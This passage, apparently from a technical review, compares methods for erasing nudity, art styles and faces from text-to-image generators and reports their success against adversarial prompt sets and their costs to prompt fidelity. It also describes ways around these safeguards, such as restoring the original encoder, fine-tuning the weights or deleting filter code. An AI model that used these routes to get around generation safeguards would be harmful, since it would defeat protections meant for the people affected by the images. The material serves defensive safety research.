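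The divergence in the inequality is also hard to measure, because the family of classifiers has to include the test "h is greater than t", which amounts to running the whole backbone. TEA trains against a small network that processes one token at a time. To check the result, Farashah and colleagues trained a linear classifier on the averaged vectors of each prompt. After the edit, it separated the groups less well at every layer, with the largest drop in the last layers. The backbone may still pick up a combination of traces that a linear classifier misses, so using the measured divergence in the inequality could give too low a figure.

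A further proof shows that the training has an end point at which the two groups of vectors are identical. The proof assumes a discriminator of unlimited power and a sufficiently flexible encoder, and it doesn't show that a few seconds of training are enough to reach that point.

### How TEA did in the tests

The table gives attack success rates in percent, measured with NudeNet, after each edit. The number next to each generator's name is its average rate before any edit.

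| Generator | Method | MMA | Ring-A-Bell | P4D | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 1.4 (92.58) | AdvUnlearn | 2.10 | 0.93 | 1.10 | 1.38 |
| Stable Diffusion 1.4 (92.58) | DES | 1.50 | 0.93 | 1.10 | 1.18 |
| Stable Diffusion 1.4 (92.58) | TEA | 1.20 | 0.00 | 2.21 | 1.14 |
| Stable Diffusion 3.5 (42.79) | DES | 17.70 | 32.91 | 23.97 | 24.86 |
| Stable Diffusion 3.5 (42.79) | TEA | 5.40 | 6.33 | 10.74 | 7.49 |
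| FLUX.1 [dev] (66.24) | DES | 13.00 | 65.82 | 16.53 | 31.78 |
| FLUX.1 [dev] (66.24) | TEA | 12.20 | 48.10 | 13.22 | 24.51 |

The three methods are practically tied on Stable Diffusion 1.4, where a rate of 0.93% on Ring-A-Bell appears to be a single image. TEA's main advantage there is that it trains in seconds. On Stable Diffusion 3.5, TEA is clearly better than DES. Its figures for FLUX.1 come from the encoders edited for Stable Diffusion 3.5, with no further training.

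TEA worked much better on Stable Diffusion 1.4 than on the two generators with T5. This doesn't prove that T5 is harder to edit than CLIP, because the backbones and the detector's mistakes also affect the figures.

TEA trains on every word because an edit limited to the concept's own words was easier to attack. Most of the difference came from the MMA prompts, whose success rate rose from 1.20% to 28.30% with the limited edit. P4D's success rate rose from 2.21% to 6.99%. Farashah and colleagues tested this only with CLIP.

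TEA skips the padding, although CLIP's padding also contains the concept. The low rates suggest that skipping it does little harm. The encoder applies the same weights at every position, so a change that corrects the real tokens probably corrects much of the padding too.

Farashah and colleagues also varied the anchors. The usual ones replace nudity with clothing, such as a dress or a robe. In a second set, they deleted the explicit word without replacing it, so that "naked woman standing at the beach" became "woman standing at the beach". The average success rate rose from 1.14% to 2.50%. They attribute the increase to ambiguous anchors such as "a woman taking a bath", which still suggest nudity. An anchor can thus describe the concept indirectly, and the method will then protect that description.

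The best evidence that TEA works beyond its training prompts comes from 4,703 prompts by real users, many of which never mention nudity. On Stable Diffusion 1.4, TEA cut NudeNet's detections by more than 99%, to eight. Detections of male bodies fell by about as much as those of female bodies, although the training pairs were mostly about women. The edit evidently changed CLIP's vectors for prompts well beyond the 50 explicit ones. Farashah and colleagues didn't run this test on the generators with T5, where it would be more informative about leakage.

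TEA also removes styles and faces, but its lead over other methods is smaller. Farashah and colleagues used LPIPS, a score of visual difference, to measure how much pictures changed after the edit. On Stable Diffusion 3.5, erasing Van Gogh changed pictures in his style by 0.46 and those in other artists' styles by 0.26. SAFREE, which alters the prompt's vectors during generation, changed the other artists' pictures more than Van Gogh's (0.49 against 0.41). On Stable Diffusion 1.4, GLoCE did better than TEA for the living artist Kelly McKernan. GLoCE adds small modules to the U-Net that switch on only for the erased concept. It changed pictures in McKernan's style by 0.35 and those in other styles by 0.01, compared with 0.38 and 0.22 for TEA. LPIPS measures any change, so a high value doesn't prove that the style is gone.

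When Farashah and colleagues erased one, five or ten celebrities, a face classifier recognised the erased people in fewer than 1% of pictures. At least 96.8% of the pictures still showed a face, which matters because a method can also get a low recognition rate by producing no face, as ESD did in more than a quarter of its pictures. GLoCE again preserved other people well, but an attack with full access to the generator brought back the erased celebrities in 38% of images, against 4% for TEA. The ordinary prompts followed five fixed templates, so the test doesn't cover descriptions such as "the first Black U.S. president".

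### Two judges, two results

NudeNet's mistakes with clothed people also affect how successful the edit looks on FLUX.1. The table shows what percentage of the same images NudeNet and LlavaGuard each classified as successful attacks.

| Prompt set | NudeNet, before | NudeNet, after TEA | LlavaGuard, before | LlavaGuard, after TEA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMA | 67.90 | 12.20 | 11.50 | 0.30 |
| Ring-A-Bell | 72.15 | 48.10 | 46.84 | 16.46 |
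| P4D | 58.68 | 13.22 | 20.66 | 0.83 |

Averaged over the three sets, the rate after TEA is 24.51% with NudeNet and 5.86% with LlavaGuard. The edit also looks more effective in relative terms with LlavaGuard, where 22% of the original rate remained, compared with 37% for NudeNet. Farashah and colleagues suggest that the sharper, more realistic skin in FLUX.1's pictures triggers a body-part detector more easily. If so, the comparison between Stable Diffusion 1.4 and newer generators exaggerates how much harder the newer ones are to edit.

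LlavaGuard may have missed some nudity, since it rated only 11.50% of the unedited generator's MMA pictures as unsafe. People would have to judge a sample of the images to show which of the two is more accurate.

Results can differ even between studies that use the same detector. Lee and colleagues and Farashah and colleagues both used NudeNet with a confidence threshold of 0.45. For the unedited FLUX.1 [dev] on the MMA prompts, the former report a rate of 25.40% and the latter 67.90%. They may have counted different body parts or generated the images with different settings. The percentage that remains after HiRM-R in one study therefore can't be compared with the percentage that remains after TEA in the other.

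Lee and colleagues used a second judge, a vision-language model that scored the safety of each image from 1 to 5. The ranking of the 13 generators on the Ring-A-Bell prompts changed with this judge. RECE fell from a shared first place to third, and TraSCE, which steers the picture during generation, fell from fifth to eighth. HiRM-R was first with both judges. A lead of a few points in success rate can therefore depend on the choice of judge.

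### One edit for many backbones, and an easy way around it

TEA's transfer to FLUX.1 shows that one edited encoder can work in quite different generators, though less effectively. Lee and colleagues also put their edited CLIP into versions of Stable Diffusion that others had fine-tuned for more attractive pictures, and in their examples a dog disappeared while its background remained. A company that maintains several generators with T5-XXL could edit the encoder once, which would be much faster than retraining each backbone.

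The price is that every encoder in a generator needs the edit, as the FLUX.1 results for HiRM show.

An encoder edit also has trouble with associations that the backbone has learned. When someone asks for the scenery of Paris, the backbone may add the Eiffel Tower because many of its training pictures of Paris contain it. Preventing this in the encoder would require changing the vectors for "Paris", which would make other pictures of the city worse. The method is better suited to concepts that particular words evoke, including words far from the concept's name, than to concepts that the backbone adds from harmless words.

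The greatest weakness is that users who have the files can put the original public encoder back. This can happen by accident, since someone who runs several generators may keep a single copy of T5-XXL for all of them. Users can also restore a concept by training. Basu and colleagues note that an attacker could fine-tune just the encoder on captioned Van Gogh paintings, and Farashah and colleagues do not test against attackers who change the weights.

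A backbone edit has the same weakness wherever the original backbone is public. These weaknesses don't matter when people can use a generator only through a website, because they can change the prompt but not the weights. In that case, an encoder edit is a strong defence that takes little compute, and adding a backbone edit would make it stronger. When people can download the generator, an encoder edit alone protects only those who don't want to get around it.

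### Decoder language models

Basu, Lee, Farashah and their colleagues tested their edits on CLIP and T5, not on the decoder LLMs that encode the prompts in Qwen-Image, Z-Image and FLUX.2. The closest evidence for those LLMs comes from research on making chat models forget facts. Lee and colleagues took the idea of random target directions from this research, specifically from RMU, a method for language models.

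Suslik, Shafran and Geva (2026), in *Don't Forget Your Embeddings*, erased 18 concepts, such as Harry Potter and the Second World War, from two small language models, Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3.1-8B. They tested each model on the concepts with open questions and with four-option multiple-choice questions, where guessing gives 25%. After erasure with RMU, Gemma answered 7.3% of the open questions correctly but 43.4% of the multiple-choice ones. With CRISP, another erasure method, the scores were 2.1% and 32.9%. The models had mostly stopped producing the facts but could still recognise some of them.

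This suggests why a model trained to forget a fact under one phrasing may still recall it under others. A language model can reach the same fact from many starting points, such as a name, the title of a work or a list of possible answers, and training that blocks one of them needn't block the rest. An image generator depends on the vectors that its backbone receives, not on the encoder's written answers. An edited Qwen3 might no longer name the painter of *The Starry Night* but still produce vectors from which the backbone can draw in Van Gogh's style.

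The effect of RMU also depends on which vectors the generator uses, because RMU changes a few middle layers. If a generator averages the vectors of all layers, those from layers before the edit still contain the concept. In a generator like Qwen-Image, which uses only the last layer, all the vectors have passed through the edited layers. Editing the first layer, which is a single point of control in CLIP, is unlikely to help here because research on language models points to the middle layers.

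Suslik and colleagues argue that existing methods overlook the token embeddings, the fixed vectors that a model looks up for each token before its first layer. Their method, EMBER, finds directions shared by the embeddings of related tokens, such as "Harry", "Hogwarts" and "wand". A second language model checks which directions belong to the concept, and EMBER then subtracts those directions from the tokens' embeddings. This changes the embeddings of at most 0.14% of the vocabulary.

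EMBER made erasure more durable. After the edited Llama models were trained on a few paragraphs about the erased concept and asked the questions again, accuracy returned to between 70% and 76% with earlier methods, and to 35% with the version of EMBER that edits both the embeddings and the later layers. The gains weren't uniform across question types. Adding EMBER to RMU on Gemma lowered the multiple-choice score from 43.4% to 29.9% but raised the score on open questions from 7.3% to 12.0%.

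HiRM and TEA both leave the token embeddings unchanged. If language-model encoders behave like the models in these experiments, a little further training would easily reverse such edits. EMBER does edit the embeddings, but it chooses tokens from English Wikipedia sentences, so in a multilingual encoder the tokens of the concept's Chinese name would keep their original vectors.

These predictions are based on models that answer questions. The English-only test suggested earlier for translations could check them on Z-Image, which has no second encoder that could reintroduce the concept. One could train TEA on English pairs for Van Gogh's style, with the chat template in place, and add test prompts that give the title of one of his paintings or describe his brushwork.

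## Changing the prompt's representation at generation time

A developer can also leave both networks unchanged and alter the text encoder's vectors before they reach the backbone. The erasure then consists of extra code that runs for every image.

### SAFREE

Yoon, Yu and colleagues (2024), in *SAFREE*, start from a short list of phrases for the unwanted concept, such as "Sexual Acts" and "Pornography" for nudity. The method then works as follows:

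1. The encoder turns each phrase into one vector. Together these vectors span a flat region of the vector space, the concept subspace.
2. For each token in the user's prompt, the program averages the vectors of all the other tokens and measures how far this average lies from the subspace. If leaving out a token puts the rest more than 1% further away than leaving out the others does on average, the program flags it.
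3. The program removes from each flagged vector the part that lies in the subspace. It then projects the result onto the space spanned by the prompt's own averages, so that the vector still resembles the original prompt.
4. The backbone uses the altered vectors for only five to nine denoising steps, more if the projection changed them a lot.

SAFREE also weakens some features inside the backbone, and it usually adds a negative prompt.

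Steps 1 and 2 depend on the unwanted phrases lying close to the words that express the concept in a prompt. This is doubtful with T5, since the vocabulary search around "nude" returned "deer". Step 2 also assumes that the concept sits in particular tokens. In a simplified example with invented numbers, the prompt "a woman in a forest, nude" has only three tokens, "woman", "forest" and "nude". Each token's vector has two entries, the amount inside the concept subspace and the amount outside it. With CLIP, "nude" is (1, 0), and "woman" and "forest" are both (0, 1), because they come before "nude" and contain nothing from it. The average of the vectors is at a distance of 1 from the subspace if "nude" is dropped, and 0.5 if one of the other words is dropped instead. The program therefore flags "nude" and removes its 1 unit, which leaves no nudity.

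With T5, "woman" and "forest" might each be (0.4, 1), since attention can carry information from later tokens to earlier ones. The distances stay the same because they measure only what lies outside the subspace. The program again flags only "nude", so 0.8 of the 1.8 units of nudity reach the backbone.

Long prompts are also a problem because few tokens will stand out. Leaving out one of 60 tokens moves the average by only about a sixtieth of the gap between that token and the rest.

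### SAFREE on generators with T5

Farashah and colleagues found that SAFREE lowered the average attack success rate from 42.79% to 25.10% on Stable Diffusion 3.5 and from 92.58% to 55.58% on Stable Diffusion 1.4. These reduced rates are 59% and 60% of the originals, so T5 seems to make no difference to SAFREE's proportional effect.

Results in *CGCE* (Nguyen and Patel, 2025) cast doubt on this. Nguyen and Patel ran SAFREE on Stable Diffusion 3 with and without its negative prompt, and on FLUX.1 [dev], which does not support negative prompts. The table shows the percentage of images in which NudeNet found nudity, averaged over five prompt sets. Infinity-2B is an autoregressive generator, not a diffusion model, and uses a smaller T5 to read prompts. The last column shows their own method, CGCE.

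| Generator | Unmodified | SAFREE | SAFREE without negative prompt | CGCE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 1.4 | 71.0 | 44.0 | not tested | 3.5 |
| Stable Diffusion 3 | 52.2 | 30.6 | 47.0 | 5.0 |
| FLUX.1 [dev] | 67.0 | not possible | 63.3 | 4.2 |
| Infinity-2B | 65.1 | 38.6 | not tested | 4.4 |

Without the negative prompt, SAFREE left 90% of the nudity on Stable Diffusion 3 and 94% on FLUX.1, so most of its success on Stable Diffusion 3 came from guidance rather than from changing the text vectors. The same may be true of the 25.10% result on Stable Diffusion 3.5.

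Nguyen and Patel blame T5, arguing that its vectors lie in a narrow cone and that a word like "woman" absorbs the meaning of "naked" from its neighbours. Some nudity remained in their example pictures even when they forced SAFREE to project every token.

The failure on FLUX.1 is real, but the evidence only partly supports the explanation that meaning spreads over the whole sentence. Kaplan and colleagues found that one or two T5 tokens usually hold most of a named thing's meaning. SAFREE also cut the nudity rate by about two fifths on Infinity-2B, which uses only T5, although Nguyen and Patel list that model among the generators where guidance-based methods fail. They also kept the negative prompt on Stable Diffusion 1.4, so their table doesn't show how much the projection achieves with CLIP. With any encoder, the second projection in step 3 can put some of the concept back, because the prompt's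 own averages may point partly towards the concept.

### CGCE

Nguyen and Patel propose an alternative, Classifier-Guided Concept Erasure (CGCE), which evaluates the prompt as a whole. They trained a small classifier to estimate the probability that a prompt contains the concept, using the encoder's vectors for 1,000 pairs of prompts written by language models. One pair is "A woman cooking in the kitchen" and the same scene with a nude woman. The classifier uses attention to compare every token with a few concept words, which also gives each token an importance score. For T5-XXL, the classifier has 9.5 million parameters, about 0.2% as many as the encoder.

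If the probability is 0.5 or less, the prompt passes unchanged. Otherwise the program moves the vectors in the direction that lowers the probability:

v_new = v − η · (‖v‖ / ‖g‖) · g

Here v is the table of prompt vectors and g is the gradient of the probability, with each token's part multiplied by that token's importance score. The program repeats the step until the probability falls below the threshold, usually after one or two steps.

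On FLUX.1, CGCE trains one classifier for T5's vectors and another for CLIP's, so it also covers the pooled CLIP vector. It cut the average nudity rate from 67.0% to 4.2%, while EraseAnything, which edits the backbone, reduced it to 46.3% in the same test. NudeNet was the only detector used for the newer generators, and it tends to flag clothed people in FLUX.1's images, but detector errors alone are unlikely to explain such a large gap.

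The most relevant test for leakage used 100 story-like prompts, each about 60 words long, that suggest nudity without using explicit terms. One describes the philosopher Diogenes in his barrel, having given up even his clothes.

| Generator | Unmodified | SAFREE | CGCE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 1.4 | 31 | 10 | 0 |
| Stable Diffusion 3 | 57 | 18 | 6 |
| FLUX.1 [dev] | 78 | 67 | 8 |

The classifier therefore recognises nudity well beyond the simple prompts it was trained on, but it may not do so for other concepts. For Van Gogh and for churches, the instructions to the language model required every unwanted prompt to include the concept's name. One example of a harmless prompt for churches is "A tall building with a bell tower." A classifier trained on such pairs learns to let through prompts that describe a church without naming it.

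Nguyen and Patel also tested HunyuanVideo, a video generator that reads prompts with CLIP and a decoder LLM, LLaVA-Llama-3-8B. On one set of prompts, the share of frames with nudity fell from 59.87% to 6.53% with CGCE and to 29.79% with SAFREE. On another set, it fell from 21.27% to 4.82% with CGCE and to 8.66% with SAFREE. So a small classifier can also find nudity in a decoder LLM's vectors.

The classifier flagged 7.18% of harmless captions with CLIP and 11.32% with T5, so it would alter about one harmless prompt in nine on a T5 generator. Nguyen and Patel's formula rescales g to the length of v, so the total change is always η times as long as the prompt's own table of vectors, however small the gradient. This contradicts their claim that the alteration is gentle because the gradient is small for harmless tokens. They set η to 1 for Stable Diffusion 3 and 1.5 for FLUX.1. On Stable Diffusion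 1.4, the CLIP score for wrongly flagged captions fell modestly, from 31.81 to 30.68, but they don't report the equivalent for T5.

### SafeGuider

*SafeGuider* (Qi, Tang and colleagues, 2025) uses a small network to classify the prompt from only the vector at the end-of-text marker, which collects information from the whole prompt. If the network rates the prompt unsafe, a search removes different combinations of tokens until the shortened prompt is rated safe and its vector still resembles the original. The encoder computes new vectors for the shortened prompt, so a removed "nude" cannot leave traces in the vector for "woman". Those traces can remain in SAFREE, which projects vectors the encoder has already computed.

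For FLUX.1, Qi and colleagues retrained the classifier on T5's vectors, which they first reduced from 4,096 to 1,024 entries. They report that the attack success rate fell from 64.55% to 6.44% on prompts by real users and from 96.43% to 0.41% on Ring-A-Bell. The two numbers in each pair probably measure different things. The first is the share of images that were unsafe, while the second seems to be the share of prompts that the classifier failed to flag, since the rate they give for Stable Diffusion 1.4, 5.48%, is also the share of harmful prompts that got past the classifier alone. The results show that the classifier can identify unsafe prompts well from T5's end marker, but not how much nudity remains in FLUX.1's pictures after the search has shortened a prompt.

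Any method that works on text vectors can miss content that the backbone adds by itself. *DTVI*, a 2026 paper, gives the example of the prompt "a woman, renaissance style, art", which doesn't mention nudity but can produce a nude portrait. The paper's method, also called DTVI, therefore removes an unsafe direction from the features inside the backbone as well.

### Asking the generator to leave something out

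The easiest intervention is to tell the generator in the prompt to forget the concept. In *Why Instruction-Based Unlearning Fails in Diffusion Models?*, Zhang, Sun and colleagues (2026) put "Please forget anything about Vincent van Gogh" in front of a request for a picture of him. The generators still drew him or his style. This request contradicts itself, so the failure is weak evidence against the method. But Stable Diffusion XL, which uses CLIP, also drew him when the prompt simply asked for an image without any "information, style, or visual attributes" associated with him.

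They then measured the instruction's effect on the vectors from Stable Diffusion 1.5's CLIP encoder. Across ten concepts, the instruction lowered the similarity between the prompt and the concept by 0.045 on average, close to the result for a control prompt that only repeated the concept. Deleting the concept's own words lowered the similarity by 0.241, while deleting words such as "forget" hardly changed it. The similarity between the pictures and the concept fell by only 0.0006, and it fell for only six of the ten concepts. The U-Net did attend to the instruction, but attended almost as much to the concept's name as before.

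Zhang, Sun and colleagues limit their conclusion to CLIP-style encoders. *Negation without Confusion* (2026) reports that generators that use both CLIP and T5 also often include things that a prompt explicitly excludes. A decoder LLM trained to follow instructions might handle such exclusions better.

Gautam, Bharati and colleagues (2026) ran a large test of negated prompts in *T2I Models Rarely Invert Negation but Often Fail to Suppress Negated Concepts*, though on unedited generators and ordinary objects. With each of three generators, they made about 152,000 pairs of pictures, one from a prompt that asks for something and one from a prompt that negates it, such as "no streetlights". Their score is how strongly detectors find the thing in the first picture minus how strongly they find it in the second, so a perfect generator would score 1.

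| Generator | Encoder | All negations | Negations with "no" or "not" |
|---|---|---|---|
| FLUX.2 klein | Qwen3 | 0.038 | 0.027 |
| Qwen-Image-2512 | Qwen2.5-VL | 0.031 | 0.011 |
| Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large Turbo | CLIP and T5 | 0.020 | 0.012 |

Detectors sometimes fail to recognize that a generator left something out, so human annotations are better evidence. Annotators still saw the unwanted content in 87.3% of the images that FLUX.2 klein and Qwen-Image generated from negated prompts. An instruction-trained encoder is therefore not enough to make a generator handle "without" correctly.

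This probably has two causes. A chat model follows an instruction by writing a reply, but when used as an encoder it writes nothing, so the backbone receives only the internal states for a text that still names the unwanted thing. The backbone also learned from captions, which seldom mention what a picture lacks. GPT-Image-1.5, a closed system, did better on the same prompts, scoring 0.093 against an average of 0.027 for the three open generators.

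The system prompt is a more promising place for an instruction, because it affects the vectors of the user's words. The closest test, by Park and colleagues, measured demographic bias in Qwen-Image's pictures of people in various occupations, on a scale from 0 (even) to 1 (completely skewed). The pictures scored 0.859 with the default system prompt and 0.845 with none. A fixed instruction to be fair made the bias slightly worse, at 0.880. The largest improvement, to 0.804, came when the language model wrote a new instruction for each prompt before encoding it.

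This suggests that a fixed system prompt such as "leave out nudity" would do little in Qwen-Image, and that having a language model examine and rewrite each request would do more. *SPOT* (2026) describes a rewriter that replaces unsafe phrases in the text, so it doesn't depend on how any encoder arranges its vectors. Its instructions also require a bright, cheerful scene suitable for very young children, even if the original mood is lost, so it would also change a request for a stormy graveyard.

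### Speed, updates and the off switch

A developer can extend these methods to a new concept without modifying the generator. SAFREE needs only a few new phrases. CGCE needs new prompt pairs and about 440 seconds of training, compared with roughly 4,500 for ESD. A CGCE classifier for T5-XXL can serve every generator that uses that encoder.

Changing the prompt's representation at generation time makes each image take longer. Nguyen and Patel measured 2.73 seconds per image on Stable Diffusion 1.4 edited with ESD, which adds no work at generation time. CGCE took 2.76 seconds and SAFREE took 4.02. Over a million images, SAFREE would add about 15 days of work on one GPU and CGCE about 8 hours. SafeGuider added an average of 11.87 seconds to a generation time of about 65 seconds, and the delay would be longer with T5-XXL because the search has to encode many shortened versions of the prompt.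 Farashah and colleagues object to the whole approach because it adds time to every image, while an edited text encoder adds none after training. The objection is fair for SAFREE and SafeGuider but weak for CGCE, which adds so little time.

Like an encoder edit, the filter is effective only where the developer runs the generator, for example behind a website. There, the developer can update the filter the same day someone finds a new way around it. Users who have downloaded the generator can delete the few lines that call the filter, which is even easier than restoring the original encoder.

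## What erasure costs in prompt fidelity

Developers replaced CLIP with larger text encoders so that generators could follow long prompts, render legible text, place the right number of objects in the right positions, and give each object the right colour. An erasure that damages these abilities removes the main reason for using the larger encoders.

Published tests support only part of the hypothesis that the damage depends on where the edit is made. Every prompt passes through the text encoder, so an edit there to erase "nude" can also disturb "three" in a request for three teapots. An edit to the backbone doesn't change the encoder's vector for "three", so it should mainly harm image quality and the model's ability to draw things similar to the erased concept.

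### Encoder and backbone edits on the usual scores

Farashah and colleagues compared their encoder edit, TEA, with other methods for removing nudity. They measured CLIP score and FID on 5,000 captions from COCO, a collection of captioned photographs. The attack success rate in the table is averaged over three sets of attack prompts.

| Generator | Method | What it changes | Attack success (%) | CLIP score | FID |
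|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 1.4 | None | | 92.58 | 31.45 | not given |
| | SPM | Backbone | 82.84 | 31.36 | 5.52 |
| | UCE | Backbone | 43.36 | 31.28 | 11.75 |
| | ESD | Backbone | 32.62 | 30.55 | 11.96 |
| | SalUn | Backbone | 4.03 | 28.80 | 36.44 |
| | GLoCE | Backbone | 3.10 | 30.16 | 13.98 |
| | AdvUnlearn | Encoder | 1.38 | 29.17 | 14.37 |
| | DES | Encoder | 1.18 | 30.48 | 14.08 |
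| | TEA | Encoder | 1.14 | 30.72 | 13.96 |
| Stable Diffusion 3.5 | None | | 42.79 | 32.25 | not given |
| | SAFREE | Prompt's vectors | 25.10 | 31.88 | 9.80 |
| | DES | Encoder | 24.86 | 32.12 | 8.87 |
| | TEA | Encoder | 7.49 | 31.13 | 11.03 |

The FID column probably compares each edited generator's images with the original generator's, not with photographs. The original has no entry, and SPM, which changed very little, scores only 5.52. If this reading is right, a low value means the edit left ordinary images nearly unchanged.

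On Stable Diffusion 1.4, prompt fidelity depends little on whether a method edits the backbone or the encoder. SPM and UCE kept the CLIP score almost intact, but they also failed to remove much of the nudity. Of the five methods that brought the attack success rate below 5%, two edit the backbone and three edit the encoder, and two of the encoder edits have the highest CLIP scores.

TEA lowered the CLIP score by 1.12 on Stable Diffusion 3.5, compared with 0.73 on version 1.4, and left more nudity. DES lowered it by only 0.13, but more than half of the successful attacks still worked. Farashah and colleagues tested no backbone edit on version 3.5, so we can't tell from their results whether one would have lowered the score less.

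Fan and colleagues tested backbone edits on FLUX.1 [dev] with 10,000 COCO captions. EraseAnything++ lowered the CLIP score from 30.87 to 30.35, less than half of TEA's loss on Stable Diffusion 3.5. ESD-u lowered it to 28.07 and UCE to 24.56. Although the generators differ, the comparison suggests that a well-designed backbone edit can reduce prompt fidelity less than TEA does. However, the two groups measured erasure differently, so the methods may not have removed equal amounts of nudity.

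### The preservation weight

TEA's training combines a loss that removes the concept with one that keeps the vectors of harmless prompts close to their original values. Farashah and colleagues varied the weight of the second loss on Stable Diffusion 1.4 while holding the weight of the first at 0.5.

| Preservation weight | CLIP score | FID | Success of MMA attack prompts (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 30.34 | 48.13 | 1.90 |
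| 1.0 | 30.65 | 46.50 | 1.20 |
| 2.0 | 30.97 | 42.63 | 11.20 |

The original generator scored 31.51 on the same captions. The FID values are much higher than in the earlier table because this test used 1,000 captions, and FID tends to rise as the sample shrinks.

Increasing the value from 0.5 to 1.0 improved fidelity without weakening the erasure. Increasing it from 1.0 to 2.0 raised the CLIP score by another 0.32, but attack prompts succeeded about nine times as often. Farashah and colleagues reversed most of that rise in attack success by also doubling the weight of the erasing loss, which gave a CLIP score of 30.70 and an attack success rate of 3.40%.

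In another experiment, they trained the edit only on the words that express nudity. The CLIP score was 30.88 instead of 30.65, but the edit was much easier to attack. Part of TEA's robustness therefore comes from changing the vectors of words such as "woman" and "forest", which lowers prompt fidelity because ordinary prompts also use those words.

Farashah and colleagues trained a linear classifier to separate nudity prompts from unrelated COCO captions, and it did so almost perfectly both before and after the edit. This shows that the edit did not simply push all prompts together. But these two groups of prompts are very different, and a classifier can separate them even if the edit has blurred smaller differences, like the one between "two dogs" and "three dogs".

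### What CLIP score and FID miss

The CLIP score covers only the first 75 or so tokens of a prompt, because CLIP's text encoder has 77 positions and two of them hold the start and end markers. FLUX.1 [dev], however, accepts prompts of up to 512 tokens.

CLIP scores can also miss errors on short prompts. CLIP was trained to match captions with pictures, which seldom required it to distinguish "a red cube on a blue sphere" from "a blue cube on a red sphere". Its vectors for the two prompts are therefore similar, and a picture with the colours swapped can score nearly as well as the correct one. FID cannot detect the mismatch either, because it does not use the prompt.

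*The Illusion of High Utility in Safety Alignment of Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* (Yousaf, Ghosh and colleagues, 2026) compares pictures from Stable Diffusion 1.4 before and after editing. An edited generator missed a bird's yellow beak in one picture and got the colours and number of vases wrong in another, yet both pictures had higher CLIP scores than the correct ones from the original generator.

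The problem also affects generators that use T5. *FlowErase-RL* reports tests on FLUX.1 [schnell] in which the researchers erased ten objects, one at a time, and checked whether the generator could still draw the other nine. After erasure with DVE, which corrects the backbone's velocity during generation, a classifier recognised the other objects in only 19.43% of pictures. The CLIP score on COCO captions fell only from 31.22 to 30.28. FID improved from 43.55 to 23.68, although a change that large may partly reflect a difference in set-up. The objects included French horns, chain saws and petrol pumps, which COCO captions rarely mention, so losing them had little effect on either score.

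A rise in the CLIP score can also be misleading. *FlowErase-RL* introduces a reward-trained method that raised the score from 31.33 to 32.57 while removing nudity from FLUX.1 [schnell], and attributes the rise to better generation overall. But with the same method, the success rate for drawing the remaining objects was 71.3% after erasing five objects, compared with 97.5% after erasing one, while the CLIP score differed by only 1.6 points.

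Developers' testing habits make this worse. For all 12 safety methods that Yousaf and colleagues surveyed, developers had reported FID, CLIP score or both as evidence that ordinary prompts still worked. *eval-unlearn* (Mansi, Raghavan and colleagues, 2026) tested 12 erasure methods on the same nine measures and likewise found large trade-offs between erasure and quality that inconsistent testing had hidden.

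### Counting, colour and position

Structured tests check whether particular details of the prompt appear in the picture. *Erasure or Erosion?* (Komaei Koma, Kasaei and colleagues, 2026) applied two of them to Stable Diffusion 1.4 after nudity removal. It tested 17 erasure methods on T2I-CompBench++, which scores colours, shapes, textures, counts and spatial relations, and 12 of those methods on GenEval. Neither test included prompts that mention nudity.

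On average, the score for positions in the plane of the picture (such as left and right) fell by 41%, for colour by 29% and for counting by 23%. Two methods, EraseDiff and Scissorhands, inflated these averages by ruining almost everything the generator drew. The median losses were 31% on position, 15% on colour and 5% on counting. Position seems to be the most fragile ability and counting fairly robust, but the original generator scored so low on position (0.117 on a scale from 0 to 1) that even a small drop is a large percentage.

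AdvUnlearn, which normally edits the text encoder, had its scores fall 56% on position and 50% on counting, while its FID barely changed, from 17.87 to 18.48. AdvUnlearn's result fits the hypothesis well, but SalUn, which edits the backbone, lost even more on both position and counting.

A method called ACE is an exception to Komaei Koma and colleagues' conclusion that strong erasure consistently damages composition. In their table, ACE removed nudity from 99.5% of the test pictures and kept its average on T2I-CompBench++ at the original level, although it lost 31% on position. The erasure test used 200 ordinary prompts, so it doesn't show whether ACE would also withstand attack prompts.

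Yousaf and colleagues compared the two kinds of edit on GenEval and TIFA. Higher scores are better on both. TIFA has about 4,000 prompts and more than 25,000 questions, such as whether a picture contains three vases, which a vision-language model answers from the picture. The GenEval average leaves out position because the original generator almost always failed that part.

| Method | What it changes | Attack success (%) | CLIP score | TIFA | TIFA, counting only | GenEval |
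|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | | 67.6 | 26.5 | 76.3 | 63.6 | 60.8 |
| RECE | Backbone | 18.1 | 26.0 | 74.8 | 61.1 | 56.2 |
| STEREO | Backbone | 2.5 | 24.6 | 69.9 | 61.9 | 46.7 |
| MACE | Backbone | 7.4 | 23.8 | 62.6 | 55.5 | 36.2 |
| AdvUnlearn | Encoder | 0.4 | 23.9 | 63.1 | 44.5 | 54.2 |
| DES | Encoder | 1.0 | 25.5 | 71.6 | 59.3 | 56.7 |
| SAGE | Encoder | 1.2 | 26.4 | 75.4 | 61.1 | 59.8 |

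AdvUnlearn did by far the worst on TIFA's counting questions, as the hypothesis predicts for an encoder edit. But on GenEval, MACE and STEREO did worse than any encoder edit in the table. MACE drew both requested objects for only 8.8% of two-object prompts, down from 34.9%. So backbone edits can also damage abilities unrelated to the erased concept.

Results for the same method vary between groups. Komaei Koma and colleagues found that MACE produced both objects in two-object prompts 24.2% of the time, nearly three times as often as in the test by Yousaf and colleagues. *SafeDiffusion-R1* (2026) reports that RECE lowered the GenEval score, with position included, from 42.08% to 38.36%, which is close to the relative loss in the table. Its own method trains the generator with rewards, using only prompts about nudity, and raised the score to 44.12%, so safety training does not always weaken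 composition.

### Why an encoder edit can blur prompts, and a repair

Yousaf and colleagues explain the losses of encoder edits by how much the edit squeezes the vectors of harmless prompts together. They give each prompt one vector z of length 1, and calculate the spread S as the average squared distance from the mean vector z̄:

S = average of ‖z − z̄‖²

They then divide the spread after the edit by the spread before it, which gives 0.80 for DES and 0.72 for AdvUnlearn. Since S uses squared distances, a ratio of 0.72 means that a typical prompt lies about 15% closer to the centre than before (√0.72 ≈ 0.85). The backbone then has smaller differences to use in telling prompts apart.

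Editing the encoder also changes which prompts it places close together. In an example from Yousaf and colleagues, the original encoder places "three golden retrievers" closest to "three dogs" and far from "cat", while an edited one may place "cat" nearby. To measure this change, they found each prompt's five nearest neighbours before and after the edit, then divided the number of neighbours in both lists by the number in either list. If three of the five remain, the overlap is 3/7, or 0.43.

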